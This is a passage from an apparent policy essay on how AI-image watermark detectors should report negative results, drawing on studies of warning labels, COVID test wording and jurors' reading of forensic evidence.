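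Showing nothing is still less practical on a page where people upload files, because they are waiting for an answer. If the page always reports a signal when it finds one, showing nothing has the same likelihood ratio as "not detected". Any advantage of showing nothing must come from how people react to it.

The stricter Microsoft rule also hides useful detections. If a friend sends you a screenshot of a ChatGPT picture, the watermark may survive, but the new file no longer matches the stored credentials. OpenAI's page would report a surviving watermark, while a tool that followed the rule would not. If the rule hid half of all detections, a negative result from a tool with the illustrative 30% coverage would lower a 50% suspicion of AI to 46% instead of 42%.

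Young and colleagues accept this loss because someone who wants to discredit a real photo can add a watermark to it by making a trivial edit with an AI tool. A detector that reads only the watermark would then make the photo look AI-made. They would prefer a result that shows which part of the picture changed. This is a good argument for explaining positive results better, but it has little to do with negative ones.

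Withholding negative results also makes it harder to find out whether a particular developer's tool made an image. A reporter who wants to know whether Gemini made a campaign picture can learn a lot from a negative result. If the detector never reports one, she has to guess whether the check ran.

An experiment could test the case for silence by showing the same pictures to three groups. One would have no tool, one would see only detections, and one would also see a carefully worded "not detected" message. Showing only detections would be the better choice if the second group trusted unmarked fakes about as much as the first did, and the third group trusted them clearly more. The experiment would also need real photos, since a display that made people doubt everything would lower their trust in fakes too. Young and colleagues say research is needed on how people respond to a mix of files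 with and without provenance data.

### Giving the tool to trained users

A developer could instead keep negative results and limit who sees them. Google's SynthID Detector, a site separate from the Gemini app, looks like an example. Google opened it to early testers in May 2025, with a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). It stayed limited to selected testers until October 2026.

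But Google's limited rollout sounds like an ordinary staged release. In its announcement, Google promised wider access later and said the product was still in development, with video and text detection due in the following weeks. Google DeepMind says it opened the site to everyone after testing it with journalists and media professionals and collecting their feedback. Google didn't say that it was protecting the public from misread negatives. *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025) lists the waitlist among the tool's caveats rather than its safeguards.

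Google also let the public check images in the Gemini app while the site was still in testing. This would have been a backwards way to protect untrained people, because they got a chatbot that added its own reasoning while professionals got the dedicated tool. The site's current FAQ is also more careful than the Gemini help page. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the FAQ, "not detected" doesn't entirely rule out AI.

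OpenAI's text detector is a better example, because the company cites missed watermarks and false positives as its reason for limiting access to approved institutions. Nvidia also plans to keep its Synthetic Video Detector from the general public, according to EBU Spotlight, though anyone can try a demo. Nvidia designed that tool for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, and it looks for statistical traces of AI generation instead of a watermark.

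Trained users have other ways to check a picture. Young and colleagues expect journalists and civil society groups to treat a result as one part of a broader analysis, which makes them less likely to over-rely on it. A fact-checker also has a better idea than most people of which generators deceivers prefer.

Restricting access to a detector also improves security. EFF warns that someone who wants to remove a watermark can keep editing a file until a public detector finds nothing, which security researchers call an oracle attack. If every forger did this before posting, every fake would come back negative, so a negative result would not be evidence against forgery. Young and colleagues want developers to add safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before opening a watermark detector to the public. Rijo reports that Google's site has daily limits and bans bulk checks by software.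 Those rules slow down an automated attack, but a patient forger with one picture may need only a few tries.

There is little evidence on how professionals use detectors, and it comes mostly from tools that look for traces of manipulation. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes 24 US journalists who played through breaking-news scenarios with access to DeFake, a deepfake detector built for reporters. They relied first on traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, and sometimes turned to DeFake when they ran into barriers such as a lack of time. The researchers warned that the tool could lead journalists to publish false information or dismiss valid media. This weakens the case for restriction, because a reporter on a deadline may use the tool in place of the broader analysis that was supposed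 to protect her from such errors.

Other professionals seem more likely to ignore a doubtful result than to trust it too much. *From Trust to Truth* (2025), a study of fact-checking in Germany and Ukraine, reports that the broadcaster Deutsche Welle tested AI detection tools and found their results on images mostly inconclusive. Its fact-checkers need concrete evidence rather than a probability, and would find it useful if a tool highlighted the part of an image with traces of manipulation. According to Rijo, Google's site flags the watermarked segments of a video or audio clip, but for an image it reports only whether a watermark exists. When a result is negative, there is nothing to highlight in any medium.

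Training doesn't prevent every misuse either. EBU Spotlight reports that some researchers and journalists upload screenshots from videos to OpenAI's verification page because it doesn't accept video. A detection could be a valuable lead, but a negative result would mean almost nothing, since nobody has published how often a watermark would show up in a single frame.

Restricting access also gives the tool to the people whose negative results are least informative, since the fakes that reach fact-checkers are the ones most likely to come from unmarked generators. Their positive results are still useful, because even at 5% coverage the detector is about 46 times as likely to flag an AI-made file as one made without AI.

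Everyone else would lose those positive results. Google says people make a million verification requests a day, according to Rijo. If 1% of them found a watermark, that would be 10,000 detections a day. A teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake picture of her can't easily get a newsroom to check it, and one detection might be all she needs to show her school. EFF adds that if the detector is secret, people may have to send private messages to the company that made the watermark, and social networks would struggle to label posts at scale.

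The case for restricting access would be stronger if trained users interpreted negative results more accurately than the public does. Researchers could give both groups the same results, put half of each group under a deadline, and compare how much their suspicions fell with the drop implied by the likelihood ratio. The Mississippi study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helps. Existing evidence makes restriction easier to defend for text, where a false alarm can harm a student, than for images.

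### Waiting until coverage is wide

A developer could also delay public release until the tool recognizes most AI output. This follows from the foundation's condition that one company control the technology, since a detector shared by all the large companies would have much the same effect. Srinivasan notes in *Detecting AI fingerprints* (2024) that a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark, so the companies would have to coordinate.

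Waiting for broader coverage makes negative results much more useful, because a negative result is stronger evidence that content isn't AI-generated when the detector covers more generators. Waiting might also prevent bad habits, since people who learn from an early detector that "not detected" means real may keep reading it that way after deceivers have moved to other generators.

The break-even formula suggests how long to wait. The woman who believed 40% of fakes can't end up worse off once the tool flags more than 60% of them, even if she believes every fake it misses. At 90% sensitivity, this requires coverage of about 67%. If she had initially believed 70% of fakes, flagging 30% would be enough, because her belief had less room to rise.

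But coverage among files made to deceive may never reach 67%. Young and colleagues expect that malicious content from open-source models won't carry these signals at all. If so, a developer who waits for wide coverage will never release the tool. Until it is released, a detector with 30% coverage flags none of the 270 in every 1,000 fakes it could have caught. Some developers can't delay release, because California's AI Transparency Act requires them to offer public detection tools.

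Google's site did cover more companies by the time it opened. In May 2025 Google had only begun adding partners, starting with NVIDIA, and by October 2026 the site also recognized output from OpenAI and Kakao. Google doesn't give this wider coverage as its reason for opening the site. The site still carries the notice "This is not a general AI detector."

Coverage among suspect files, measured over time, would be the most useful evidence for or against waiting. A newsroom can estimate the product of coverage and sensitivity from the share of exposed fakes that its tool had flagged. In the earlier imaginary newsroom, that share was 2 of 40, or 5%, far below any threshold that would make the tool safe by this test. If it stayed there for years while the large companies all adopted watermarks, there would be no point in waiting longer, and the developer would have to choose between releasing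 a tool whose negative results are weak evidence and never releasing one.

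## Whether people read "not detected" as "authentic"

The case against partial detectors depends on how much more people trust content when it carries no mark. Psychologists first measured this effect with warnings on news headlines, years before social networks began labeling AI images.

### Warnings on some headlines

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began marking some false news stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how such warnings affect readers' belief in stories without them. Fact-checkers can't check every story, so one without a warning may have passed a check or may never have been checked. A reader who thinks it might have passed has some reason to believe it more.

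In their first study, 5,271 Americans recruited online each rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half true and half fabricated. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw Facebook's warning on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline by about 0.032. The group that saw warnings rated the headlines without one about 0.011 higher than the other group did, and the increase was about the same for false headlines as for true ones.

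Both effects are tiny, and Pennycook and colleagues suspected that many participants hadn't noticed or understood the warning. Even so, 21.5% of the people they asked thought fact-checkers had checked and verified the unmarked headlines.

In the second study, the researchers instead stamped "FALSE" in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content on social media, said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. The instructions explained what the stamps meant and that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. The table shows the share of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

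| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | 29.8% (no stamp) | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | 40.9% (no stamp) | None stamped | 46.0% |

The "FALSE" stamps cut sharing of the stamped headlines nearly in half, but they made people more willing to share unstamped false headlines. When "TRUE" stamps were added, people became slightly less willing to share them than with no stamps at all. Once people could see what a confirmed headline looked like, they had less reason to think an unstamped one had passed a check. The share of participants who thought unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

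A camera's Content Credentials are the closest thing a detector has to a "TRUE" stamp. If a tool sometimes reported "camera credentials found," users could more easily see that "not detected" is much weaker evidence of authenticity. But stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that lacked one. EFF worries that people will similarly distrust honest photographers whose cameras add no credentials.

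Trusting unmarked content more can be reasonable. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, each person saw 20 unstamped headlines, 16 true and 4 false, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% for the whole set. In Pennycook and colleagues' formal model, anyone who follows Bayes' theorem trusts unmarked headlines more, whatever their prior. How much more depends on the share of false headlines that fact-checkers catch. If they caught only 5%, the chance that an unstamped headline was true would rise from 50% to about 51%, too little to justify a noticeable increase in trust.

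The same share determines whether warnings do more good than harm. In the second study, a stamp lowered sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and the lack of one raised it by 6.4. The two effects cancel out when about 32% of false headlines carry a stamp. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at one-third, but they note that a missing warning may have less effect if people believe that most headlines go unchecked. That possibility remains a guess because they didn't vary the share of marked headlines within a study.

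### Labels on some AI images

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same pattern with AI images. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in Instagram's style. Six contained news photographs, and six contained images made or altered with AI that had circulated on social media. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really taken place.

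The labels lowered the ratings of AI images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.27 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The two wordings worked equally well. Ratings of unlabeled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. That is 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100).

When Pawelczyk and colleagues estimated the effect separately for real and AI-generated images, trust in unlabeled real photographs rose by 0.024, while trust in unlabeled AI images rose by only 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Most of the extra trust may therefore have gone to real photographs. The study had too few participants to settle this, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

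By the same arithmetic as for the headlines, AI labels would break even when about 17% of AI images carry one, or about 11% if the smaller gain is right. The hypothetical detector with 30% coverage and 90% sensitivity flags 27% of AI-made files, above both thresholds. At 5% coverage it flags 4.5%, below both. The comparison is probably too harsh on detectors, because someone who asks whether a picture came from AI and gets a detection will surely lose more confidence in it than someone who sees a label in a feed.

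The participants were also good with the internet and young, with an average age of about 31. Only four of the 877 were 65 or older. Older participants tended to rate the AI images as more authentic, so the sample leaves out many of the people who might be easiest to fool.

A much larger project, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, supports the main finding. In two survey experiments, 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Those who saw labels on only some of the AI images rated unlabeled content as more authentic. Labels also made people less likely to believe and share posts with AI images, even when the claim in the post was true. Some readers evidently concluded that a story was false because its picture was AI-generated.

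The reverse error would be to conclude from "no AI" that a story is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU and asked whether each post's claim was true. The posts paired human-made or AI images with true or false claims, with six posts for each combination. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. In a third group, a third of the images were labeled incorrectly, with some AI images unlabeled and some human-made images labeled "AI-Generated".

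The labels helped people reject false claims paired with AI images, raising the chance of a correct answer from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people in the labeled groups were more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims paired with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is guessing, against 0.47 for the control group. That gap barely reached statistical significance, but the changes for particular kinds of post were clearer.

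In the second group, a missing label correctly meant that no AI was involved. Yet the second and third groups did not reliably differ in how they judged human-made images with false claims. Perfect coverage didn't protect people because they took the absence of AI to mean that a post was authentic. The 2019 photograph of a flooded street, posted as last night's storm, is this kind of post. Even if a developer's detector recognized every AI model in the world, a correct "not detected" might still make that post more convincing.

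Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations. People may assume that the platform labels all false content, or the labels may draw their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. Under the second explanation, a detector might do less harm than labels in a feed, because someone who uploads a picture is already suspicious of it. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. It was also artificial, because half of the claims were false and the researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with AI images.

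### Doubt without any label

Many people don't believe that an unlabeled picture is real. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults a real article about protests in California. Some saw it with the original news agency photograph and others with a closely matched picture made with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Each picture appeared with or without a line stating its source. Participants then had to say whether the image was AI-generated.

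Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said that AI had made it. For the unlabeled AI picture, the figure was 45.8%, so people were in effect guessing. With the agency's credit below the real photograph, 42.9% said that AI had made it. Only an explicit AI label on the AI picture significantly raised the share who said so.

This is strong evidence that people don't simply assume an unlabeled picture is authentic. It is weaker evidence against the implied authenticity effect, which is a change in trust once people know that some content gets labeled. Participants saw a single picture and had heard nothing about a labeling system, so the missing label gave them little to reason from. The question may also have inflated the numbers, because it mentioned AI, allowed only yes or no, and came after the article. The experiment also used only one photograph, which may have looked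 unusually artificial.

High initial doubt also leaves more room for a negative result to reassure people, and some reassurance is good if the photograph is real. In the UK experiment, people who believed the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet lower, even if they had seen the real photograph. People weren't assigned to these beliefs at random, so the belief may not have caused all of the difference. A correct negative result could spare an honest news organization some of that suspicion, though a photo credit, another short line of text about a picture's origin, hardly helped.

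Other findings suggest that people don't treat a missing label as a guarantee. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67.3% of the group with perfect labels said they had noticed AI images without one, although there were none. The question was somewhat leading, but the answers suggest that participants didn't trust the system to catch everything. The researchers note that Altay and Gilardi found no spillover from AI labels on text headlines to unlabeled headlines, but the researchers think pictures may work differently. They also cite a review of 67 papers in which people were more prone to doubt trustworthy news than to believe false news.

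However, doubt doesn't stop people from relying on labels, which may be all they have if the picture itself offers no clue. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), researchers recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. The faces were labeled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all, and some labels were wrong. The measured brain responses were the same for real and AI-generated faces but differed with the label. Mitrevska and colleagues see this as a reason to label human-made content as well, which is similar to what the "TRUE" stamps did for headlines. Their sample was small, and a brain response to a face is very different from a decision about whether to believe a news story.

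### From a feed to an upload

These experiments all tested labels that people see while looking at posts, not the result a detector gives after an upload. The two situations differ in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

Someone scrolling through a feed may not notice that a picture has no label, but someone who uploads a file to a detector is waiting for an answer. She may take a "not detected" message from Google or OpenAI as an expert's verdict, which could reassure her much more than a missing label would. On the other hand, she usually sees no positive results for other files, so she lacks the contrast with labeled pictures that makes unlabeled ones seem authentic in a feed. She also starts out suspicious and may not be easily reassured.

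The label experiments can't show whether stating a detector's scope would work better than a bare "not detected", because an unlabeled post in a feed has no text to which a caveat could be added, as a detector's answer does. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention a somewhat closer study by Feng and colleagues, which tested indicators modeled on Content Credentials. Participants confused the credibility of the indicator with that of the picture or video. A person could make the same mistake with a detector by assuming that a picture is reliable because the check is.

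In a direct test, researchers would ask people how likely a picture is to be AI-made, let them run a check, randomly vary the wording of the negative result, and then ask again. They should also ask whether the picture shows what its caption claims, because the survey with human-made images suggests that people may get this wrong even when they correctly judge whether AI made the picture. Medical researchers have already run experiments much like this.

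### Negative results in medicine

A medical test can miss a disease just as a detector can miss a watermark, so a patient with a negative result still has some chance of being ill, which doctors call the residual risk. The UK's National Health Service required its cervical screening programme to call a negative smear test a "normal smear result". Marteau and colleagues (2001), in *Women's understanding of a "normal smear test result"*, studied how women understood that phrase and compared ways of explaining the residual risk.

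Recchia, Schneider and Freeman (2021), in *How do the UK public interpret COVID-19 test results?*, ran an experiment with 1,744 people who matched the UK population in age and sex. Everyone read about John, who felt ill and whose doctor thought there was a 50% chance that he had Covid-19. Half then read that his laboratory swab test was positive, and half that it was negative. Some got no further information. The others read an official explanation from the UK, the US or New Zealand, or an extended version of the UK text that spelled out the uncertainty, with anything that identified the country removed.

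The official texts explained negative results in very different ways. The NHS text stated that a negative result means "the test did not find coronavirus" and didn't mention that tests can be wrong. The American text said the person "probably" hadn't been infected when the sample was taken. The New Zealand text, which was much longer, gave accuracy figures from laboratory studies and warned that tests work less well in the real world.

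On average, people who read about a negative result put the chance that John had Covid-19 at 38%, and the wording made no detectable difference to that average. Based on the accuracy figures that Recchia and colleagues cite, the right answer was about 24%, so people were less reassured than they should have been. This may be partly because many people say "50%" when they mean "I don't know". Close to half of the participants in a pilot study typed "50%", which is why the main study used a slider.

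Wording did change how many people were certain. Of those who read the NHS text, 19.8% answered 0% or 100%, compared with 11.8% of those given no explanation and 5.8% of those who read the New Zealand text. These figures combine positive and negative results, and the NHS text presented positive results as certain, which may account for some of the difference. But participants' advice for people with a negative result showed the same pattern. Of those who read the NHS text, 17.4% thought that John, who still had symptoms, definitely shouldn't isolate himself, compared with 3.8% of those who read the New Zealand text, although each of these groups had fewer than 180 people.

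The NHS sentence about negative results closely resembles OpenAI's policy of reporting only what the check found. The sentence is accurate and draws no conclusion, yet more people gave a categorical answer after reading the NHS text than after reading nothing. Readers may take an official explanation that doesn't mention errors to mean that errors aren't a concern. A detector that prints "no supported signal" without a caveat could give the same impression.

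Participants found the New Zealand text harder to understand, and they trusted the test result slightly less after reading it. The small loss of trust is probably an improvement, since people should not treat the result as final. Recchia and colleagues also found that people trusted positive results more than negative ones whichever text they read. People would be right to treat results from provenance detectors the same way.

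A single word can also change how people read a result. In *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2*, 1,204 people each read one of six descriptions of an antibody test, which looks for signs of a past infection. The description explained that people with antibodies had a lower risk of catching the virus again. While 57.9% understood this, 14.5% thought there was no risk at all, and that mistake was more common when the description used the word "immunity". The study concerned a positive result, not a negative one, but it still gives detectors a good reason to avoid words such as "authentic", "verified" or "clear", which imply more than a missing watermark can support.

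Accuracy figures may need an explanation. A later experiment, *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests*, told people how often home tests go wrong, but it was probably too small to detect a real effect. The researchers hadn't told participants why the tests miss infections, and they suggest that doing so might have made the unreliability easier to grasp. A detector's developer could easily explain that screenshots and other companies' AI can cause a "not detected" result, which is easier to picture than a percentage.

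A caveat can also be short. One Covid-19 screening programme, which tested samples in batches, reported negatives by text message as "not detected" and used "negative" only for conventional individual tests. *Assessment of the Effective Sensitivity of SARS-CoV-2 Sample Pooling* reports that each result also included a disclaimer, about eight words long, that a negative test does not exclude infection. A similar disclaimer would fit on any detector's result screen.

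The choice between the two bodies of evidence changes the outcome for the woman who believes 40% of 1,000 fakes before checking them. John's negative test moved people from 50% to 38%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 0.61. If "not detected" had the same effect on her, her belief that each unflagged fake is real would rise from 40% to about 52%. With 30% coverage, the detector would flag 27% of the fakes, and her average belief across all 1,000 would fall slightly, to about 38%. With 5% coverage, it would rise to about 50%, leaving her clearly worse off than before she checked.

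The label experiments suggest a milder effect. If her trust in unflagged fakes rose by only two points, as it did for unlabeled images in the German study, a detector with 5% coverage would leave her about where she started, and one with 30% coverage would help a lot. At wide coverage, both kinds of evidence favor having the detector. At very low coverage they disagree, and the Covid-19 experiment gives little reason to hope that a better caveat would correct people's average estimate, because none of the texts changed it. A caveat could still reduce the number of people who treat the result as final.

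The two figures may not apply to detectors. Covid-19 tests were constantly in the news in 2020, and the participants had already formed opinions about how accurate they were. Most people have never heard of SynthID. They might give its negative results less weight than a laboratory test's, or more weight if all they know is that Google made it.

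## Whether readers can use weak evidence and base rates

Readers of a negative result have to give weak evidence a little weight, in the right direction, and combine it with the base rate, which is the share of checked files that are AI-made. Psychologists have found that most people do badly at both tasks, though the studies used trials and medical tests instead of detectors.

### When weak evidence backfires

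Brown University (2011) announced experiments showing the weak evidence effect, in which people take weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Participants rated how likely an outcome was, from 0 (impossible) to 100 (definite). Some first read a fact that slightly favored the outcome, such as a European Union pledge of 9,000 troops during the war in Afghanistan. According to *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty*, these people thought the outcomes less likely than people who read no such fact, although people who judged the facts separately considered them supportive.

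Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) looked for the same effect with trial evidence in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*. They gave 494 students and online workers a summary of a larceny trial in which an expert testified that a shoe mark incriminated the defendant. Some participants were told the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000. Others were given the matching phrase from a British verbal scale, which was "weak or limited", "moderately strong" or "very strong" support.

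A likelihood ratio of 4.5 should raise a 50% belief in guilt to about 82%. In *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, Perkins describes a talk by Martire about how people responded to such evidence. People who read the number became only slightly more confident of guilt, and people who read "weak or limited" became less confident than they had been before seeing the evidence.

The strong evidence caused a different problem. A ratio of 495,000 changed people's beliefs no more than a ratio of 450 did. Eldridge (2019), in *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony*, notes that participants' beliefs shifted in the right direction but over 350,000 times less than the expert intended. That amounts to treating a ratio of 495,000 as a ratio of about 1.4 at most.

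A second experiment with 411 people included some evidence that favored the defendant. The weak evidence effect appeared again with incriminating evidence, but not with evidence that favored the defendant. This matters for detectors because a negative result is closer to evidence that clears someone.

The team's 2014 follow-up used a burglary trial, 404 participants and more ways of presenting the evidence. The stronger evidence had a ratio of 5,500. Morrison and colleagues give the weaker ratio as both 5.5 and 55, but only 5.5 fits the phrase "weak or limited", which covers ratios from 1 to 10. The table shows how many people given the weaker evidence changed their beliefs in the wrong direction.

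| Presentation | Share who moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| "Weak or limited" alone | 64% |
| A mark on an unnumbered line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| "Weak or limited" with the whole verbal scale | 32% |
| The number alone | 13% |

Printing the whole scale halved the problem, which supports showing it to detector users. The experiments give less support to SWGDAM's replacement of "weak" with "limited". The phrase that misled people contained both words, so the results don't show whether "limited" alone would do better.

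The effect seems to fade quickly as the evidence gets stronger. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, tested no ratio below 100, which the expert could call "moderate support". Only 6% to 8% of their 541 participants thought guilt less likely after the incriminating evidence. This mistake was more common with moderate evidence (9.9%) than with very strong evidence (3.7%), and the format made no difference. Readers are therefore probably most likely to make it when the evidence is weak, as a detector's evidence for "no AI" nearly always is.

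### Words, numbers and flat conclusions compared

Thompson and Newman's participants read about a woman whose attacker had left either DNA on a bathroom faucet or a shoeprint on a freshly waxed floor. At first, they learned that the laboratory's test was inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted to convict. They then read that the DNA or the shoe was consistent with the defendant's. The expert described the strength of this evidence in one of three ways:

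- the share of random people or shoes that would also match
- a likelihood ratio
- a phrase, such as "moderate support"

Of those who read about DNA, 24.1% now voted to convict, compared with 9.9% of those who read about a shoeprint, although the stated strength of the evidence was the same. People evidently had their own ideas about how good each method was. The strength of the DNA evidence affected verdicts however the expert explained it, but the strength of the shoeprint evidence affected them only when the expert gave the share of random shoes that would match. An explanation that works for a well-known method may therefore fail for an unfamiliar one, and most people know even less about watermarks than about shoeprints.

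Participants also overestimated how well they understood the evidence. They rated their understanding at 6.03 out of 7 on average, but 63.6% accepted at least one statement that misinterpreted the expert's figure as the chance that the defendant was the source. Among people given a ratio, 85.6% accepted such a statement, compared with 26% of those given a phrase. Some of this gap may be due to the test's wording, since the false statements sounded much like the numerical testimony.

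About half of the participants (49.1%) also agreed that the evidence had little value because many other people or shoes could have left the trace, a mistake called the defense attorney's fallacy. A detector's user would make the same mistake by ignoring a negative result that lowers the odds that OpenAI made a picture tenfold, just because watermarks sometimes disappear. Ignoring that result would be nearly correct if the question were whether any AI made the picture.

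Flat conclusions persuade people more than numbers do. In *Calibrating the perceived strength of evidence of forensic testimony statements*, Busey and Klutzke (2023) asked 126 fingerprint examiners and 188 members of the public to place statements on a line. The line ran from the most support imaginable that two prints came from different fingers to the most support imaginable that they came from the same finger. The public tended to put the strongest flat conclusion on each conclusion scale at the very top, and statements with numbers lower down. Unlike the examiners, they didn't distinguish between "identification" and "extremely strong support".

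If people read detector results the same way, the flat denial on Google's help page will sound stronger to them than any likelihood ratio. Busey and Klutzke's participants first watched an eight-minute video and sorted each set of statements before placing them, so people who glance at a result on a phone may distinguish even less between the statements.

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that presented numerical likelihood ratios to participants, including these experiments by Martire's and Thompson's teams, and concluded that the literature doesn't show which format works best. In every format, people generally gave stronger evidence more weight, but far less than Bayes' theorem requires. A ratio of a million often had the effect of a ratio below ten. Phrases produced more weak evidence effects, while numbers seemed to produce more confusion between the ratio and the odds, though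 the tests for that confusion may have exaggerated it.

The reviewers recommend that future studies concentrate on numbers, because a phrase has no exact meaning apart from the range that a scale assigns to it. This argument is theoretical and doesn't show that people understand numbers better. The reviewers also found no experiments on wording such as "the findings are slightly more probable if" one hypothesis is true, which is the kind of phrase the Forensic Science Regulator recommends. All the verbal formats that researchers tested described "support" for a hypothesis, so it is unknown whether the Regulator's wording would avoid the weak evidence effect.

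The reviewers suspect that people don't respond gradually to ratios. In one experiment, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect, while ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 had a larger effect that was about the same for all three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450, and that ratios on the same side of it differ little in effect. The illustrative tool's ratios, about 10 for "not our AI" and 1.4 for "no AI", are both well below that threshold, so if they are right, readers might treat a useful answer and a nearly useless one as the same.

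Explaining the ratio has helped little. In one experiment in the review, participants watched videos of an expert, and some received an explanation of how to apply the ratio. The results exclude people who started at even odds, because nobody could tell whether they had reasoned correctly. Among the rest, 7 of the 232 people who got the explanation used the ratio as Bayes' theorem requires, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not get it.

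### Weak support for "not AI-made"

Suppose a detector labels its negative result "weak support" for the view that no AI made a picture. A reader who shows the weak evidence effect would become more convinced that AI made the picture. This mistake is the opposite of the earlier concern, that people would be too reassured by a negative result.

With the illustrative detector, a negative result should lower a 50% suspicion of AI to about 42%. A reader who gave the result the right weight in the wrong direction would end up at 58%, which is too suspicious of an honest photographer's picture. If 64% of readers did that and the rest updated correctly, the average would be about 52%, and a researcher who looked only at the average might decide that the message had almost no effect.

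This inference is untested. The experiments that Morrison and colleagues reviewed concerned DNA, fingerprints, footwear and voice recordings, and none used a provenance detector. The strongest reason to doubt that the effect would carry over is in Martire's own data, where "weak or limited" support for the defendant didn't make people think he was guilty. If readers treat "no AI" like "not guilty", weak support for it may not make them think AI was used.

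But people are less ready to presume that a picture is real than that a defendant is innocent. Few of Thompson and Newman's participants would convict before they saw good forensic evidence, so weak evidence for the defendant would have agreed with what they already thought. In the UK experiment by Adena and colleagues, almost half of the people who saw a real, uncredited news photograph said AI had made it. For them, weak evidence for "no AI" would contradict their first impression, as weak incriminating evidence does for a juror.

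The reader's view of the source probably matters too. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) studied a game with five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wanted a judge to believe that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other wanted the judge to believe that they averaged less. Each revealed one stick. A six-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer", but a judge who expects the contestant arguing for "longer" to show the longest stick available can infer that the other four are short.

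The researchers first asked participants which stick a contestant would choose. Among the 485 people (67% of the sample) who expected the contestant to choose the strongest evidence, weak evidence moved beliefs in the wrong direction. Linglib's *Weak Evidence Effect*, an online summary of the data, gives their average judgment as 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral.

These people's reversal was a reasonable inference about a contestant who wanted to win, much like the one the students drew from the maths teacher who praised only James's punctuality and clothes.

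Readers might mistake "weak support" for the claim that a company's product didn't make a damaging fake for a poor defense, since the company has an obvious interest in proving that claim. But the detector reports the same result for every file without a signal, so the company didn't select it as its best evidence. A tool could reduce the misunderstanding by explaining that this is the strongest negative result it gives.

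A number would probably cause fewer reversals than a phrase, judging by the 13% and 64% in Martire's follow-up, but readers can still confuse it with odds. Someone who reads "1.4 times as likely" as odds will believe there is a 58% chance that no AI was involved, whether the picture is a cousin's holiday photo or the minister taking a bribe, because that reading ignores everything they already knew about the picture.

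### Leaving out the base rate

Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked for the chance that each man was an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the set had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The average answers were 55% and 50%, much too close together.

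One sketch contained nothing that would help distinguish an engineer from a lawyer, so people should have relied on the base rate, which was 70% in one group and 30% in the other. Both groups put the chance at 50%. People used the base rates correctly when they had no sketch, but the uninformative sketch led them to ignore them.

A negative result from a detector with very low coverage is almost as uninformative as that sketch. At 5% coverage, someone who is 90% sure that AI made a picture should still be almost 90% sure after a "not detected". If she reacts as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did, she may decide that the odds are 50% because the evidence doesn't settle the question. Telling her only "we can't tell" could have the same effect, although it's true of the detector. It would be safer to tell her that the result gives her no reason to change her mind.

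Bar-Hillel used a different example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1980). In a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night. A witness says it was green, and tests show that he identifies each color correctly 80% of the time. In 100 such accidents, he would call 12 of the 15 green cabs green, but also 17 of the 85 blue ones, so the chance that the cab was green is 12 in 29, or 41%. Many people put the chance at 80%.

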